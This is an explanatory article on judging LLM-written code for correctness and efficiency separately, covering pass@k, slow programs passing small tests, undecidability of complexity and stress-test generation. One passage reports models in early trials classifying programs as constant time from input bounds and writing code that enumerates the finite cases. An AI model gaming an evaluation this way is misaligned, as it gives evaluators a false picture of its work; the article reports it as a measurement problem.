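# Correct but Too Slow: Evaluating Correctness and Algorithmic Efficiency Separately in LLM-Generated Code

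## What it means to pass tests and to meet a complexity requirement

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and researchers mostly grade those programs by running them on test inputs and comparing the outputs with known answers. The goal is to assess *functional correctness*, which means that the program returns the right output on every valid input, but tests check only the inputs they contain. *Algorithmic efficiency* is a separate property that describes how much time and memory a program needs, and especially how fast that need grows as the input gets larger. A correct program can still be far too slow on large inputs, and tests that use only small inputs will not reveal this.

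Many of the problems and much of the vocabulary come from programming contests, which date back to the 1970s according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). Contestants send a program to a server, which runs it on hidden tests to check both its output and its speed.

### A sum over pairs

A program can have one of these two properties without the other, as a problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder shows. In *Sum of product of pairs*, problem C of AtCoder Beginner Contest 177, the program is given a list of N whole numbers and must compute the sum of the products of all pairs. For the list 1, 2, 3, the answer is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. N can be as large as 200,000, each number can be as large as a billion, and the program must finish within two seconds. Because the sum can get very large, the program must output only the remainder after dividing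 the sum by 1,000,000,007.

The obvious program goes through the pairs one by one:

```python
MOD = 10**9 + 7

def all_pairs(A):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(A)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(A)):
            total = (total + A[i] * A[j]) % MOD
    return total
```

A small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote this double loop in C++ for He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, a study of test suites that misprints the contest number as 117. The loop is correct. It is also unnecessary. Squaring the sum of the whole list produces every number's square once and every pair's product twice, so subtracting the squares and halving leaves the answer:

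```python
def by_formula(A):
    s = sum(A)
    q = sum(a * a for a in A)
    return (s * s - q) // 2 % MOD
```

For 1, 2, 3 that is (36 − 14)/2 = 11.

The double loop computes N(N − 1)/2 products. At N = 1,000 that is 499,500 products, which a modern computer finishes in a fraction of a second. At N = 200,000 it is about 20 billion, while the formula needs 200,000 squarings and about 400,000 additions. The two sample inputs on AtCoder's page have three and four numbers. Both programs print the right answer immediately on lists that short, so both would pass a test suite built only from small lists.

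The formula is also easy to get wrong in C++. Python's integers grow as needed, so the code above can halve the exact difference and take the remainder last. A C++ program usually has to take remainders along the way to keep its numbers within 64 bits. In the official solution notes, *Sum of product of pairs*, evima warns that such a program cannot then simply divide by two. It has to multiply by the modular inverse of 2, which is 500,000,004. An easier linear method multiplies each new number by the running total of the numbers before it. CharlotteL's C++ program, *提出 #16749309* (the title means "submission"), used this method, and the judge accepted it with a running time of 72 milliseconds. The judge's test files included max_01 and max_02, presumably lists of the maximum length.

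### Growth, constants and the clock

Big-O notation is the standard way to describe how the number of operations grows with input size. Florida State University's *Asymptotic Relations and Notation* defines a function g(n) as O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that 0 ≤ g(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. The double loop computes N(N − 1)/2 products, which is never more than ½N², so it takes O(N²) operations, with c = ½. It does not take O(N) operations, because for any constant c, N(N − 1)/2 exceeds cN once N is larger than 2c + 1. The formula takes O(N) operations.

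Strictly, O is only an upper bound, so the formula's running time is also O(N²). Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, complained about writers who rejected a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)", as if O gave a lower bound. Theta (Θ) denotes a bound from both above and below. Most people who write about generated code say O(n²) when they mean Θ(n²), which does little harm as long as the reader knows.

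Complexity normally refers to the *worst case*, the largest number of steps a program takes on any input of a given size. This makes no difference for the pair sum, since every list of length N takes the same number of steps. It matters a good deal in another problem that He and colleagues describe, which is to add up the lengths of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program follows each path edge by edge. If each new node is attached to a randomly chosen earlier one, the paths are short, and a tree of 100,000 nodes takes roughly a million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the same program takes about five billion. Its worst case is quadratic, and large random tests would miss it. To catch it, graders need a *stress test*, a large or specially built input that makes a slow algorithm exceed the time limit.

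A program's *complexity class* is the growth rate of this worst-case running time, ignoring constant factors. The same notation describes memory use. The two Python functions above hold the whole list, so they need O(N) memory. CharlotteL's program needs only O(1) memory because it reads one number at a time and keeps two running values.

The word "efficiency" often refers to something other than the complexity class, such as the constant factor. A double loop that visits every pair in both orders and halves the total does twice the work of the one above but is in the same class. A large constant can also make an algorithm in a better class slower at every practical input size. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) mention a way to multiply n × n matrices in O(n^2.55) operations that almost nobody uses, because it beats the ordinary O(n³) procedure only on impractically large matrices.

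Measured running time is how long one program takes on one machine with one input. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) points out that this time depends on the hardware and the particular tests, while the complexity class is a property of the algorithm. Running time also depends on the programming language. Li and colleagues note that some hard contest problems can be solved within the time limit only in faster languages such as C++.

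A time limit measures running time and tests a program's complexity class only indirectly. If a machine computes a billion of the double loop's products per second (a generous round figure), the loop needs 20 seconds at N = 200,000, ten times the two-second limit. At N = 50,000, which looks like a large test, it needs only 1.25 seconds, so the quadratic program passes.

### Stated and implied requirements

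A *complexity requirement* is an upper limit on how time or memory may grow with input size. AtCoder's page doesn't name a complexity class, but the input size and time limit imply a requirement. A contestant who sees 200,000 numbers and a two-second limit can calculate that checking every pair would take too long. In *Sum of Product*, the official notes to a nearly identical AtCoder problem, en_translator explains that evaluating every pair is O(N²) and does not finish in time. Contest setters rely on such implied requirements, and Li and colleagues observe that input sizes and time limits often eliminate the easier, naive attempts.

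Inferring the required complexity class from the input bounds relies on rough rules. He and colleagues' instructions for a test-generating model give O(n) for n up to a million and O(n²) for n up to a thousand as examples of reasonable complexity. The pair-sum problem's limit of 200,000 lies between the two, and it rules out a quadratic method but doesn't require a linear one. At that limit, an O(N log N) program would take about 3.5 million steps (using log base 2), which fits easily within two seconds.

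A *stated* requirement names the complexity class in the prompt, as when Chambon and colleagues ask a model to solve a problem in O(n) time. It is stricter than a time limit in one respect, because an O(n log n) program fails an O(n) requirement even though it would finish within a contest's time limit. A stated requirement also covers lists of any length, whereas a time limit applies only to lists up to the maximum length. A quadratic program with a very small constant factor could therefore in principle meet an implied requirement and still fail a stated one.

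Some tasks have no requirement of either kind. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, includes one that asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Its description gives no maximum length or time limit, so a grader has to set a standard before calling a solution too slow. Ordinary software often lacks a stated requirement too. Chambon and colleagues open with a junior developer whose quadratic program passes every test case and then fails in production on millions of records. The requirement it failed to meet existed only in how people used the program.

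### Verdicts and pass@k

A *functional test* is an input and a way to recognise a correct output, usually by comparing it with a stored answer. Contest judges also limit time and memory, and they return a verdict. The most relevant verdicts here are *accepted*, *wrong answer* and *time limit exceeded*. The rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), define *time limit exceeded* as running for too long on at least one test case. On the judging site Kattis, according to its *How judging is done*, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests meets a two-second limit, but one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds does not. Kattis counts processor time, so spreading the work over several threads does not help a program meet the limit.

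Each verdict means less than its name suggests. Kattis stops at the first error, so a wrong answer on the fourth test leaves open whether the program would have been fast enough on the fifth. When a program runs out of time, Kattis doesn't check its output. Even *accepted* means only that the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell". In AtCoder's *Glossary*, the verdict likewise means that the program passed all the tests.

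Research on language models usually boils verdicts down to one number, *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all functional tests. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. For each problem they draw n programs from the model (200 in their main experiments), count the c programs that pass, and compute

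pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that consist entirely of failures. When fewer than k programs failed, no such selection exists and the estimate is 1. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n.

Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k from the pass rate c/n is biased. Suppose a model's programs pass half the time, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw n = 2 programs. Both fail with probability ¼, exactly one passes with probability ½, and both pass with probability ¼. The estimator returns 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.75. The shortcut returns 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625. The estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent samples are themselves a fair draw of k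 programs.

The formula does not measure speed. Whether a slow program counts towards c depends only on the test inputs and the grader's time limit.

### Four outcomes, one score

A program can pass or fail the tests, and it can meet or miss the complexity requirement, so there are four possible outcomes. The pair sum problem has an example of each.

| Output | Complexity requirement | Example | Small tests only | Full-size tests, two-second limit |
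|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Met | The formula, halved properly | Pass | Pass |
| Correct | Missed | The double loop | Pass | Fail: time limit exceeded |
| Wrong | Met | The formula, but halving the remainder | Pass on AtCoder's two samples | Fail once a test exposes the error |
| Wrong | Missed | The double loop with j starting at i, which adds in the squares | Fail | Fail: either verdict |

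The program in the third row makes the mistake that evima describes. It takes the remainder first and then halves it, rounding down. This works whenever the true answer's remainder is below about 500 million, as it is in both of AtCoder's samples. For the list 1, 600,000,000, the program wrongly prints 99,999,996. On the two samples alone it is a *false positive*, a program that passes the tests but gives wrong answers on some valid input. The double loop is a *slow positive* on the same samples because it gives correct answers and passes but breaks the time requirement. Adding more small examples might well reveal the first program's wrong answers, but it would never reveal that the double loop is too slow.

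Adding full-size tests keeps programs that are too slow from passing, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose two models each pass on 40 attempts out of 100. One model's 60 failures are all double loops that are correct but too slow, while the other's are all wrong answers. The models get the same score, but someone trying to improve the first should work on its choice of algorithm, while the second has a more basic problem. To distinguish them, a grader has to record correctness and efficiency separately, for instance with a joint rate over all attempts and a conditional rate over the correct ones. The verdicts alone are not always enough, because the rules from ICPC (2024) point out that a program that is both wrong and too slow can be judged either a wrong answer or over the time limit.

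Chen and colleagues partly separated slow programs from wrong ones when they tested Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, which was far weaker than the models now in use. They ran it on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, with a three-second timeout. Besides the ordinary score, they reported a lenient one that also counted programs that timed out on some tests but failed none. With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems by the ordinary score and 7.94% by the lenient one. This means that for more than half of the problems in the lenient count, every program that gave no wrong output timed out on at least one test. The gap was much smaller at the introductory level, where the scores were 25.02% and 27.77%. The lenient scores are upper limits on the share of problems Codex solved correctly, since some of the programs that timed out may also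 have been wrong.

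## What a finite set of runs can show about growth

A full-size test catches the double loop because AtCoder fixes the longest list in advance. A complexity class covers lists of every length, which no test suite can do. Take any set of tests, let `LIMIT` be the length of the longest list in it, and combine the two pair-sum functions:

```python
def switches(A):
    if len(A) <= LIMIT:
        return by_formula(A)
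    return all_pairs(A)
```

On every test this program uses the formula and takes linear time. When the input is even one number longer than the largest test, it runs the double loop, so its class is O(N²). Swapping the two branches gives a program that takes quadratic time on every test but is still O(N), because the definition of O ignores input sizes below n₀. A finite set of runs therefore can't prove that a program belongs to a class, or that it doesn't.

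Any finite set of timings is consistent even with O(1), because c can be set to the largest timing. This would still be true if the definition dropped n₀ and required g ≤ c·f on every input, as *O-notation in Algorithm Analysis* (Rutanen, 2013) argues it should.

Ordinary software does change method at a threshold, though nobody is likely to write `switches` on purpose. Chambon and colleagues mention that CPython, the standard Python interpreter, multiplies whole numbers by the schoolbook method up to a certain length and by Karatsuba's method beyond it. The time to multiply two d-digit numbers grows as about d² below the threshold and about d^1.585 above it, so timings taken only below it would suggest the wrong class. Timings are evidence about growth only if we assume that the program has no such switch at larger input sizes.

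### Reading the program instead

A grader could look for the switch in the code. That works for the pair-sum functions, whose steps are easy to count, but no algorithm can do it for every program. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, credits Emanuele Viola with a proof, posted on a question-and-answer site, that for any fixed k no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine runs in O(n^k) time. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that works by reading and writing symbols on tapes.)

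The proof relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every program H, whether H ever stops when someone starts it with no input. Given any H, we can write a second program W that does the following:

1. Read the input and find its length n.
2. Simulate H for n steps.
3. If H is still running, stop.
4. If H has finished, waste n² steps and then stop.

If H never halts, W never reaches step 4 and always takes linear time. If H halts after five million steps, W takes quadratic time on every input longer than that. W therefore runs in linear time exactly when H runs forever, so anyone who could decide for all programs whether they run in linear time could also decide whether they run forever. If W wastes n^(k+1) steps instead of n², the same argument works for O(n^k). W works like `switches`, except that the value of `LIMIT` is hidden in the behaviour of H.

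W always halts and never needs more than quadratic time, so the problem stays undecidable even if we know both of those facts beforehand. Xu, in *Are runtime bounds decidable for anything nontrivial?*, draws the general conclusion from Viola's proof. Knowing a larger bound doesn't make a smaller one decidable, as long as the smaller one is at least linear. (W needs linear time just to find out how long its input is.)

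Replacing the class with an exact step limit T(n) barely helps. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Turing Machines*, Gajser (2016) proves that, for machines with several tapes, checking such a limit is undecidable exactly when T(n) ≥ n + 1 for every n. The threshold is n + 1 because a machine can count steps by moving along its input while it simulates H on the other tapes. If the limit is lower than n + 1 at some length, a machine that keeps to it cannot read past a fixed point in its input, so a finite check is enough.

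There is one exception, the single-tape Turing machine, which has to keep time and simulate H on the same tape and so needs more steps. Gajser (2015), in *Verifying whether One-Tape Turing Machines Run in Linear Time*, shows that such a machine runs within Cn + D steps on all inputs if it does so on all inputs up to a certain length, which depends on C, D and the machine's number of states. Finitely many runs can therefore prove a bound on growth for these machines, but there are too many runs to carry out in practice. For a machine with ten states and a limit of 2n + 1 steps, the theorem's formulas give a sufficient length of about 2.9 million symbols, and every possible input up to that length has to be checked. One-tape machines that run in linear time can also recognise only very simple patterns, so the exception has little bearing on ordinary programs.

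Exact limits are also easier to refute than growth classes. A single run can refute the claim that a program takes at most 100n steps, but refuting O(n) takes infinitely many runs, because for every constant c there must be an input on which the program takes more than cn steps. Hajek (1979), in *Arithmetical hierarchy and complexity of computation*, proved that the set of linear-time machines is "Σ⁰₂-complete". Spector (2011), in *Polynomial Turing machines*, quotes Hajek's remark that the same holds for quadratic time. Membership in such a set has the form "there is a constant such that for all inputs…", and no reformulation can remove either the "there is" or the "for all". Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question correctly could not decide membership.

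All these results concern procedures that must work on every program. The essay *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* warns against the common misreading that nobody can tell whether a program will halt without running it. Static analysers and hand-written proofs can likewise establish the running time of many individual programs, but they can't do so for every program without error.

Reading code also requires knowing how long each operation takes. Chambon and colleagues point out that a Python loop that builds a string one character at a time with `s += c` is usually linear in practice, because CPython extends the string in place. The loop looks quadratic because each addition seems to copy everything so far. Adding `t = s` inside the loop does make it quadratic, because the second reference to the string prevents CPython from extending it in place.

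### What a timeout proves

Apart from timing noise, a single timeout proves that the program needed more than the allowed time on that input and machine, but it doesn't show that its running time belongs to a worse growth class.

Suppose a compiled program takes n² steps at one nanosecond each, and an interpreted program takes n log₂ n steps at one microsecond each.

| n | n² steps at 1 ns | n log₂ n steps at 1 µs |
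|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 s | 0.010 s |
| 10,000 | 0.10 s | 0.13 s |
| 50,000 | 2.5 s | 0.78 s |
| 200,000 | 40 s | 3.5 s |

The two times are equal where n = 1,000 log₂ n, at about n = 13,700. The quadratic program is faster below that size, so a test suite that stopped at 10,000 items would rank the programs wrongly for inputs above that size. With 200,000 items and a two-second limit, both programs time out, although one is in the complexity class the problem setter probably intended. A thousandfold difference in time per step is large, but a smaller one only moves the crossing point, which falls near n = 1,000 for a factor of 100.

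Contest time limits have this weakness in practice. Chambon and colleagues call timeouts noisy and note that the limits in contest datasets can be badly calibrated for a given problem and language, which is one reason their benchmark ignores them.

### Why neighbouring classes look alike

Constant factors matter less if a grader compares the same program at two sizes. If the running time is T(n₁) at size n₁ and T(n₂) at size n₂, the *effective exponent* between them is

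b = log(T(n₂)/T(n₁)) / log(n₂/n₁).

If the running time is c·n^k, the constant cancels and b = k, so b is 1 for a linear program and 2 for a quadratic one. If the running time is c·n log n, going from n = 10⁴ to n = 10⁶ multiplies n by 100 and log n by 6/4, so the running time grows by a factor of 150 and b = log 150 / log 100 ≈ 1.09. A grader that classifies a program as linear whenever b is within 0.15 of 1 will therefore accept every O(n log n) program at these sizes, even with perfect timing.

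Larger inputs make n log n growth harder to distinguish from linear growth, which has a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. The slope of n log n at a single point is 1 + 1/ln n, which is 1.11 at ten thousand, 1.07 at a million and 1.05 at a billion. It exceeds 1.15 only for n below about 790, where a program may finish in microseconds and fixed overhead can easily account for most of the measured time.

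A tighter tolerance is hard to apply on real machines because running time over this range grows 150-fold for an n log n program and 100-fold for a linear one. A linear program also slows 150-fold if its time per item rises by half, as can happen when the data no longer fit in the processor's fast cache memory. Fixed startup time has the opposite effect, making growth look slower. If an n log n program takes 50 nanoseconds per step and 20 milliseconds to start up, the timings are about 27 milliseconds and 1.02 seconds, and b comes out at 0.79, which suggests slower than linear growth. A quadratic program is easier to distinguish from either because its running time grows 10,000-fold over the same range.

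Chambon and colleagues ran their timing-based classifier three times on the same 12,800 attempts by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Any two runs assigned the same class about 97% of the time. Among the disagreements, 114 were between O(n) and O(n log n) and 65 between O(1) and O(log n), though 69 were between O(n) and O(n²), so noise can occasionally confuse classes that are further apart. These figures measure only consistency, and a classifier could be perfectly consistent while labeling every O(n log n) program as linear.

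A stated O(n) requirement is therefore hard to enforce by timing the code if the likely alternative is O(n log n), so someone has to inspect the algorithm.

### Worst, average and amortised cost

As with the random and chain-shaped trees, inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work. Rutanen counts the comparisons needed to sort playing cards. Insertion sort, which places each new card by comparing it with those already on the table, needs 8,386,560 comparisons for 4,096 cards in the worst case. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines sorted sequences into longer ones, needs at most 45,057. If the cards are already in order, however, insertion sort needs only 4,095 comparisons and merge sort needs 24,576. Insertion sort is therefore better on sorted input despite its worse complexity class, and the difference grows with n.

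Quicksort is harder to grade because its speed can depend on the order of the input. It picks one element as the pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each part the same way. If the pivot is always the first element and the list is in random order, the parts tend to be reasonably balanced, and sorting 100,000 distinct numbers takes about two million comparisons. If the list is already sorted, each split removes only the pivot, and sorting takes 99,999 + 99,998 + … + 1 comparisons, or about five billion. Random tests will essentially never produce such an order, however long the lists are.

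This quicksort is O(n log n) on average over random orders and O(n²) in the worst case. An average-case label requires a probability distribution over inputs. Chambon and colleagues see no principled way to choose one, so they reject average-case labels and aim for the worst case. They acknowledge that their tool measures a lower bound on the true worst case, because it can try only some kinds of input.

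Hash tables raise the same problem in more common code. A Python set stores each item at a position calculated from the item's *hash*, a number derived from its value, so adding an item takes constant time on average. CPython uses a small integer as its own hash, so an adversary can choose integers that map to the same positions. Each insertion then has to search past the items already there, and n insertions take quadratic time. Chambon and colleagues say that competitive programmers guard against this by mixing a random constant into the keys, and that a generator of random inputs will never produce the attack. Taken literally, a worst-case requirement of O(n) would rule out many Python programs that people call linear. To allow them, the requirement should be written in terms of "expected time" and specify whether anyone may choose inputs to attack the hash function.

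*Amortised* time is the total time for a sequence of operations, spread over the sequence. Unlike average-case time, it involves no probabilities. Consider an array that doubles its capacity whenever it is full, copying its contents to the new space. A single append can take linear time because it may copy every element. But over n appends the copies add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is less than 2n, so the amortised time per append is constant for every possible sequence. A grader can judge the array fairly by timing the whole program, but timing only the slowest append would make it look too slow.

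Timing experiments cannot separate some amortised bounds, such as O(m·α(n)) and O(m). Union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, can take O(log n) for one operation, but m operations together take O(m·α(n)). Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that Chambon and colleagues put it below 4 for any n a computer could ever handle.

### Bounds in several variables

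Many inputs have more than one size. A graph has n vertices and m edges, and visiting all of it takes O(n + m) time if the program stores a list of neighbours for each vertex. The running time looks linear in n if a grader enlarges the graph while keeping m close to n, and quadratic if m grows like n². Chambon and colleagues use this example to show that both measurements are correct but only the two-variable bound describes the program. If the program instead stores a table of all possible edges, the traversal takes O(n²) time whatever m is, so a test on dense graphs alone would not distinguish the two versions.

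The choice of graphs can also hide a difference between algorithms. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm takes O((n + m) log n) time with a binary heap as its priority queue and O(m + n log n) with a Fibonacci heap. On sparse graphs both bounds reduce to O(n log n). They differ only on dense graphs, and only by a logarithmic factor, which is hard to measure for the reasons above.

Even the definition of O becomes uncertain with two variables, because "large enough" no longer has an obvious meaning. A common textbook version requires the bound to hold whenever m and n are both above some threshold. Rutanen shows the problem with a small program that loops n times if m = 0 and otherwise does nothing. The loop never runs once m is at least 1, so if only the additions in the loop are counted, this definition allows a bound of zero on the program's running time. But a different program can call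 it with m = 0 and take linear time.

In a 2008 report on asymptotic notation with multiple variables, Rodney Howell had found a flaw of this kind and concluded, in Rutanen's account, that no definition could have all the properties people want. Rutanen replies that Howell's assumptions were too strong and that the argument rules out only the textbook version. A definition that requires the bound to hold on every input, with no thresholds, satisfies the eight properties Rutanen sets out, and Rutanen proves that no other definition does. Little existing work needs correcting, because this definition agrees with the version that ignores an input only when all its sizes are small, provided that resource use is always positive and the sizes are whole numbers. Rutanen says that this covers most published analyses. For a grader, the lesson is to include inputs where one size is large and the other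 tiny.

### Requirements with input bounds

Practical requirements, however, limit the input. To meet AtCoder's limits for the pair sum, a program only has to handle finitely many inputs. A judge can stop each run after two seconds, so the halting problem doesn't arise. With `LIMIT` set to 200,000, `switches` meets the requirement because no permitted input reaches the slow branch. Complexity class can't distinguish between programs that always halt if inputs can't grow, because they are all formally O(1).

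This reply holds for contests and for any software whose largest input is known. Chambon and colleagues use n = 300,000 as an example of an input bound. At that size, a quadratic algorithm needs about 16,000 times as many operations as an O(n log n) one, and a difference in constant factors could almost never make up for that.

Input bounds are less useful for judging how a program will scale when input size has no specified limit. Chambon and colleagues therefore discard the bounds and enlarge inputs to as much as 3,000 times their original size, so an accepted quadratic solution still counts as quadratic. They also had to tell the models to assume unlimited input. In early trials, some models used the bounds in the problem description to classify a program as constant time, and some wrote code that listed the finitely many cases.

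Even with bounds, nobody can run every permitted input. The pair-sum problem alone allows roughly 10 to the power of 1.8 million lists. The stress tests have to include the inputs that take a long time to process, and finding them requires some knowledge of the algorithms that people or models are likely to submit.

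## How often test suites accept programs that are too slow

To measure how often a test suite accepts slow programs, researchers need another way to identify the slow ones. One group did this by reading the code. Later groups compared a suite's verdicts with those of the official contest judge, or searched for inputs on which programs the judge had already accepted would fail.

### Why small tests stay small

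The term *slow positive* comes from Li and colleagues, who checked the tests they used for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for solving contest problems. They had copied problems and tests from the contest site Codeforces into a dataset called CodeContests, then generated many more tests. For each suite, they took 50 problems that one of their small models had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

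| Test suite | Tests per problem | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Correct and fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| CodeContests, before the additions | 12.4 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 42% | 54% |

Li and colleagues report the share of programs that were wrong and the share that were wrong or slow, so the last two columns are calculated by subtraction. A later paper by He and colleagues cites the combined 46% for the final version as if all of those programs were correct but slow. On HumanEval, 30% of the passing programs were wrong. There is no figure for slow programs because most HumanEval problems have no time limit.

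The extra tests, together with a filter that dropped poorly tested problems, nearly eliminated the wrong programs. Each row covers only the programs that passed that suite, so removing the wrong ones increased the share that were slow, from 26% to 42%. That rise doesn't mean the new tests let more slow programs in. Among the correct programs alone, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48, though that drop could be chance. The 42% is based on only 50 programs and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 56%. It also comes from a one-billion-parameter model that had a million attempts at each problem, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model's first attempt is a slow positive.

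The new tests did so little to catch slow programs because they were made from short tests. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so Li and colleagues could copy only the shorter ones. They mutated these by flipping bits in binary inputs, randomly increasing or decreasing integers, and swapping or changing characters. They kept a mutated input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it.

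Such changes can expose a mishandled special case, but they barely change the input's length. A pair-sum list of 400 characters holds at most about 200 numbers, for which the double loop computes 19,900 products. Changing those numbers doesn't bring that count any closer to the 20 billion products of a full-size test. Raising N to 200,000 while still listing only 200 numbers makes the input invalid.

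### Programs that print large inputs

Language models are bad at writing out 200,000 numbers that satisfy a problem's rules, but they can write a short program that prints them. He et al. used this to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote ten small inputs directly and then a Python function that returned a random input within the stated ranges. The researchers ran this function 20 times. If the problem had only a few kinds of answer, such as yes and no, GPT-4o instead wrote one function for each kind, so that the tests would not all have the same answer.

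Large random inputs are enough to stop the double loop, but not the naive program for summing path lengths in a tree, which is slow only on deep trees such as a chain. Two generators for that problem might look like this, with node 0 as the root and each function returning the parents of the other nodes:

```python
import random

def random_tree(n):
    return [random.randrange(i) for i in range(1, n)]

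def chain(n):
    return [i - 1 for i in range(1, n)]
```

Both can produce valid trees of the maximum size, but only the chain is a stress test for the naive program.

To get inputs like the chain, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe several flawed solutions, such as brute-force ones, identify situations in which they would fail or run out of time, and write an input generator for each situation. They call these inputs *hacking* inputs, after the contest custom of "hacking" a rival's accepted program by finding an input that breaks it. They ran each generator ten times and used up to eight human-written solutions to produce the expected outputs.

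*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses one generator to list every possible small input. Another produces large random inputs and extreme values, including some aimed at common greedy algorithms and at hash tables. A third builds structures that maximise the work of particular algorithms, to catch programs in the wrong complexity class. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 80 candidates from a generator for ordinary inputs and 20 from one for corner cases. Its description of corner cases covers boundary values, empty inputs and extreme values. That should produce trees of the maximum size, but it doesn't specifically require any of them to be a chain.

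### What the larger suites catch

He et al. compared HardTests with two earlier suites, CodeContests and TACO, on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. For TACO, a 2023 dataset, a language model wrote the test inputs directly. Three models each wrote ten programs per problem, and the official judges or official tests supplied the true verdicts. He et al. also took ten human-written submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems.

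*Correct but Too Slow* reports *precision*, the share of programs passing the suite that the official judge also accepts, and *recall*, the share of officially accepted programs that pass the suite. A slow positive, which is a correct program that passes the suite but is too slow for the judge, lowers precision just as a wrong program that passes does. The table gives precision first, then recall, both as percentages averaged over four difficulty bands.

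| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests has the best precision on programs from all three models, and its lead is largest for the smallest model. TACO does slightly better on human submissions. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers are more likely to write correct but inefficient code, which larger tests catch. Of the models' incorrect programs, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human submissions. All three models are now old, so the share may be quite different for current ones.

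The hacking inputs made the most difference on fairly easy problems, at the second of seven difficulty levels. For the smallest model's programs at that level, precision was 44.4% with the small inputs alone, 53.2% with the random inputs added, and 95.0% with the hacking inputs added too. The hacking inputs reduced the number of bad programs that passed from about 88 to about five for every 100 good ones that passed. Recall fell by only one point. Some of the programs they caught must have been wrong rather than slow, since the hacking inputs target both. For GPT-4o's programs at the same level, precision barely rose because it was already 97.0% without the hacking inputs.

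Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 model-written programs for each. Their full test suite accepted 1.3% of the programs that the official judge rejects. It accepted 1.4% without the generator aimed at time limits, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Removing the exhaustive small inputs instead raised the rate to 1.7%.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. When Zhou and colleagues removed the time-limit generator, their suite still had large random inputs, which cause any program that is slow on all large inputs to time out. The random inputs from He and colleagues also accounted for much of the improvement in their results, raising average precision for the smallest model from 42.4% to 64.7% before the hacking inputs raised it to 79.2%. Specially built inputs help only if some of the tested programs are fast on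 random data but slow in the worst case, which depends on the problems and on who wrote the code.

Neither experiment reports how many of the bad programs that passed were slow rather than wrong. Of these audits, only the 2022 hand count separates the two, so the later ones don't show how far the rate of slow positives has fallen.

### Searching for an input that breaks a program

It is easier to attack one program whose code you can read than to generate a test suite that works against every program anyone might submit. The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site, lets users attack programs that have already passed all its tests. A user submits an input, and the site checks that the input is valid and runs both a reference solution and the target program on it. If the target fails, the site adds the input to its tests and rejudges every full-score program.

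*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark that draws on these attacks. Its harder set has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before another user found an input that made them give a wrong answer, crash or exceed the time limit. Many of the site's problems come from national and international olympiads, so even tests written by experts miss such programs. The set can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it isn't a random sample of accepted programs. It contains only failures that users looked for and found, with at most ten per problem.

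The closest available figure to a rate comes from another 5,060 full-score programs with no known failing input. Xu and colleagues had language models attack these programs by searching for inputs that would make them fail. Given many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded against more than 10% of them. The share across the whole site is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included more programs from problems with a history of successful attacks. The 10% also includes wrong programs as well as slow ones.

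In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Arbiter, to carry out this kind of search. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also automate it in *CodeHacker*. Arbiter receives a problem statement and one program. It can write and run its own code, but it has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. It outputs a verdict and an explanation. For a suspected fault, it also outputs a short Python program that prints an input meant to trigger the fault. A separate judge then checks that the input is valid and that the program fails on it.

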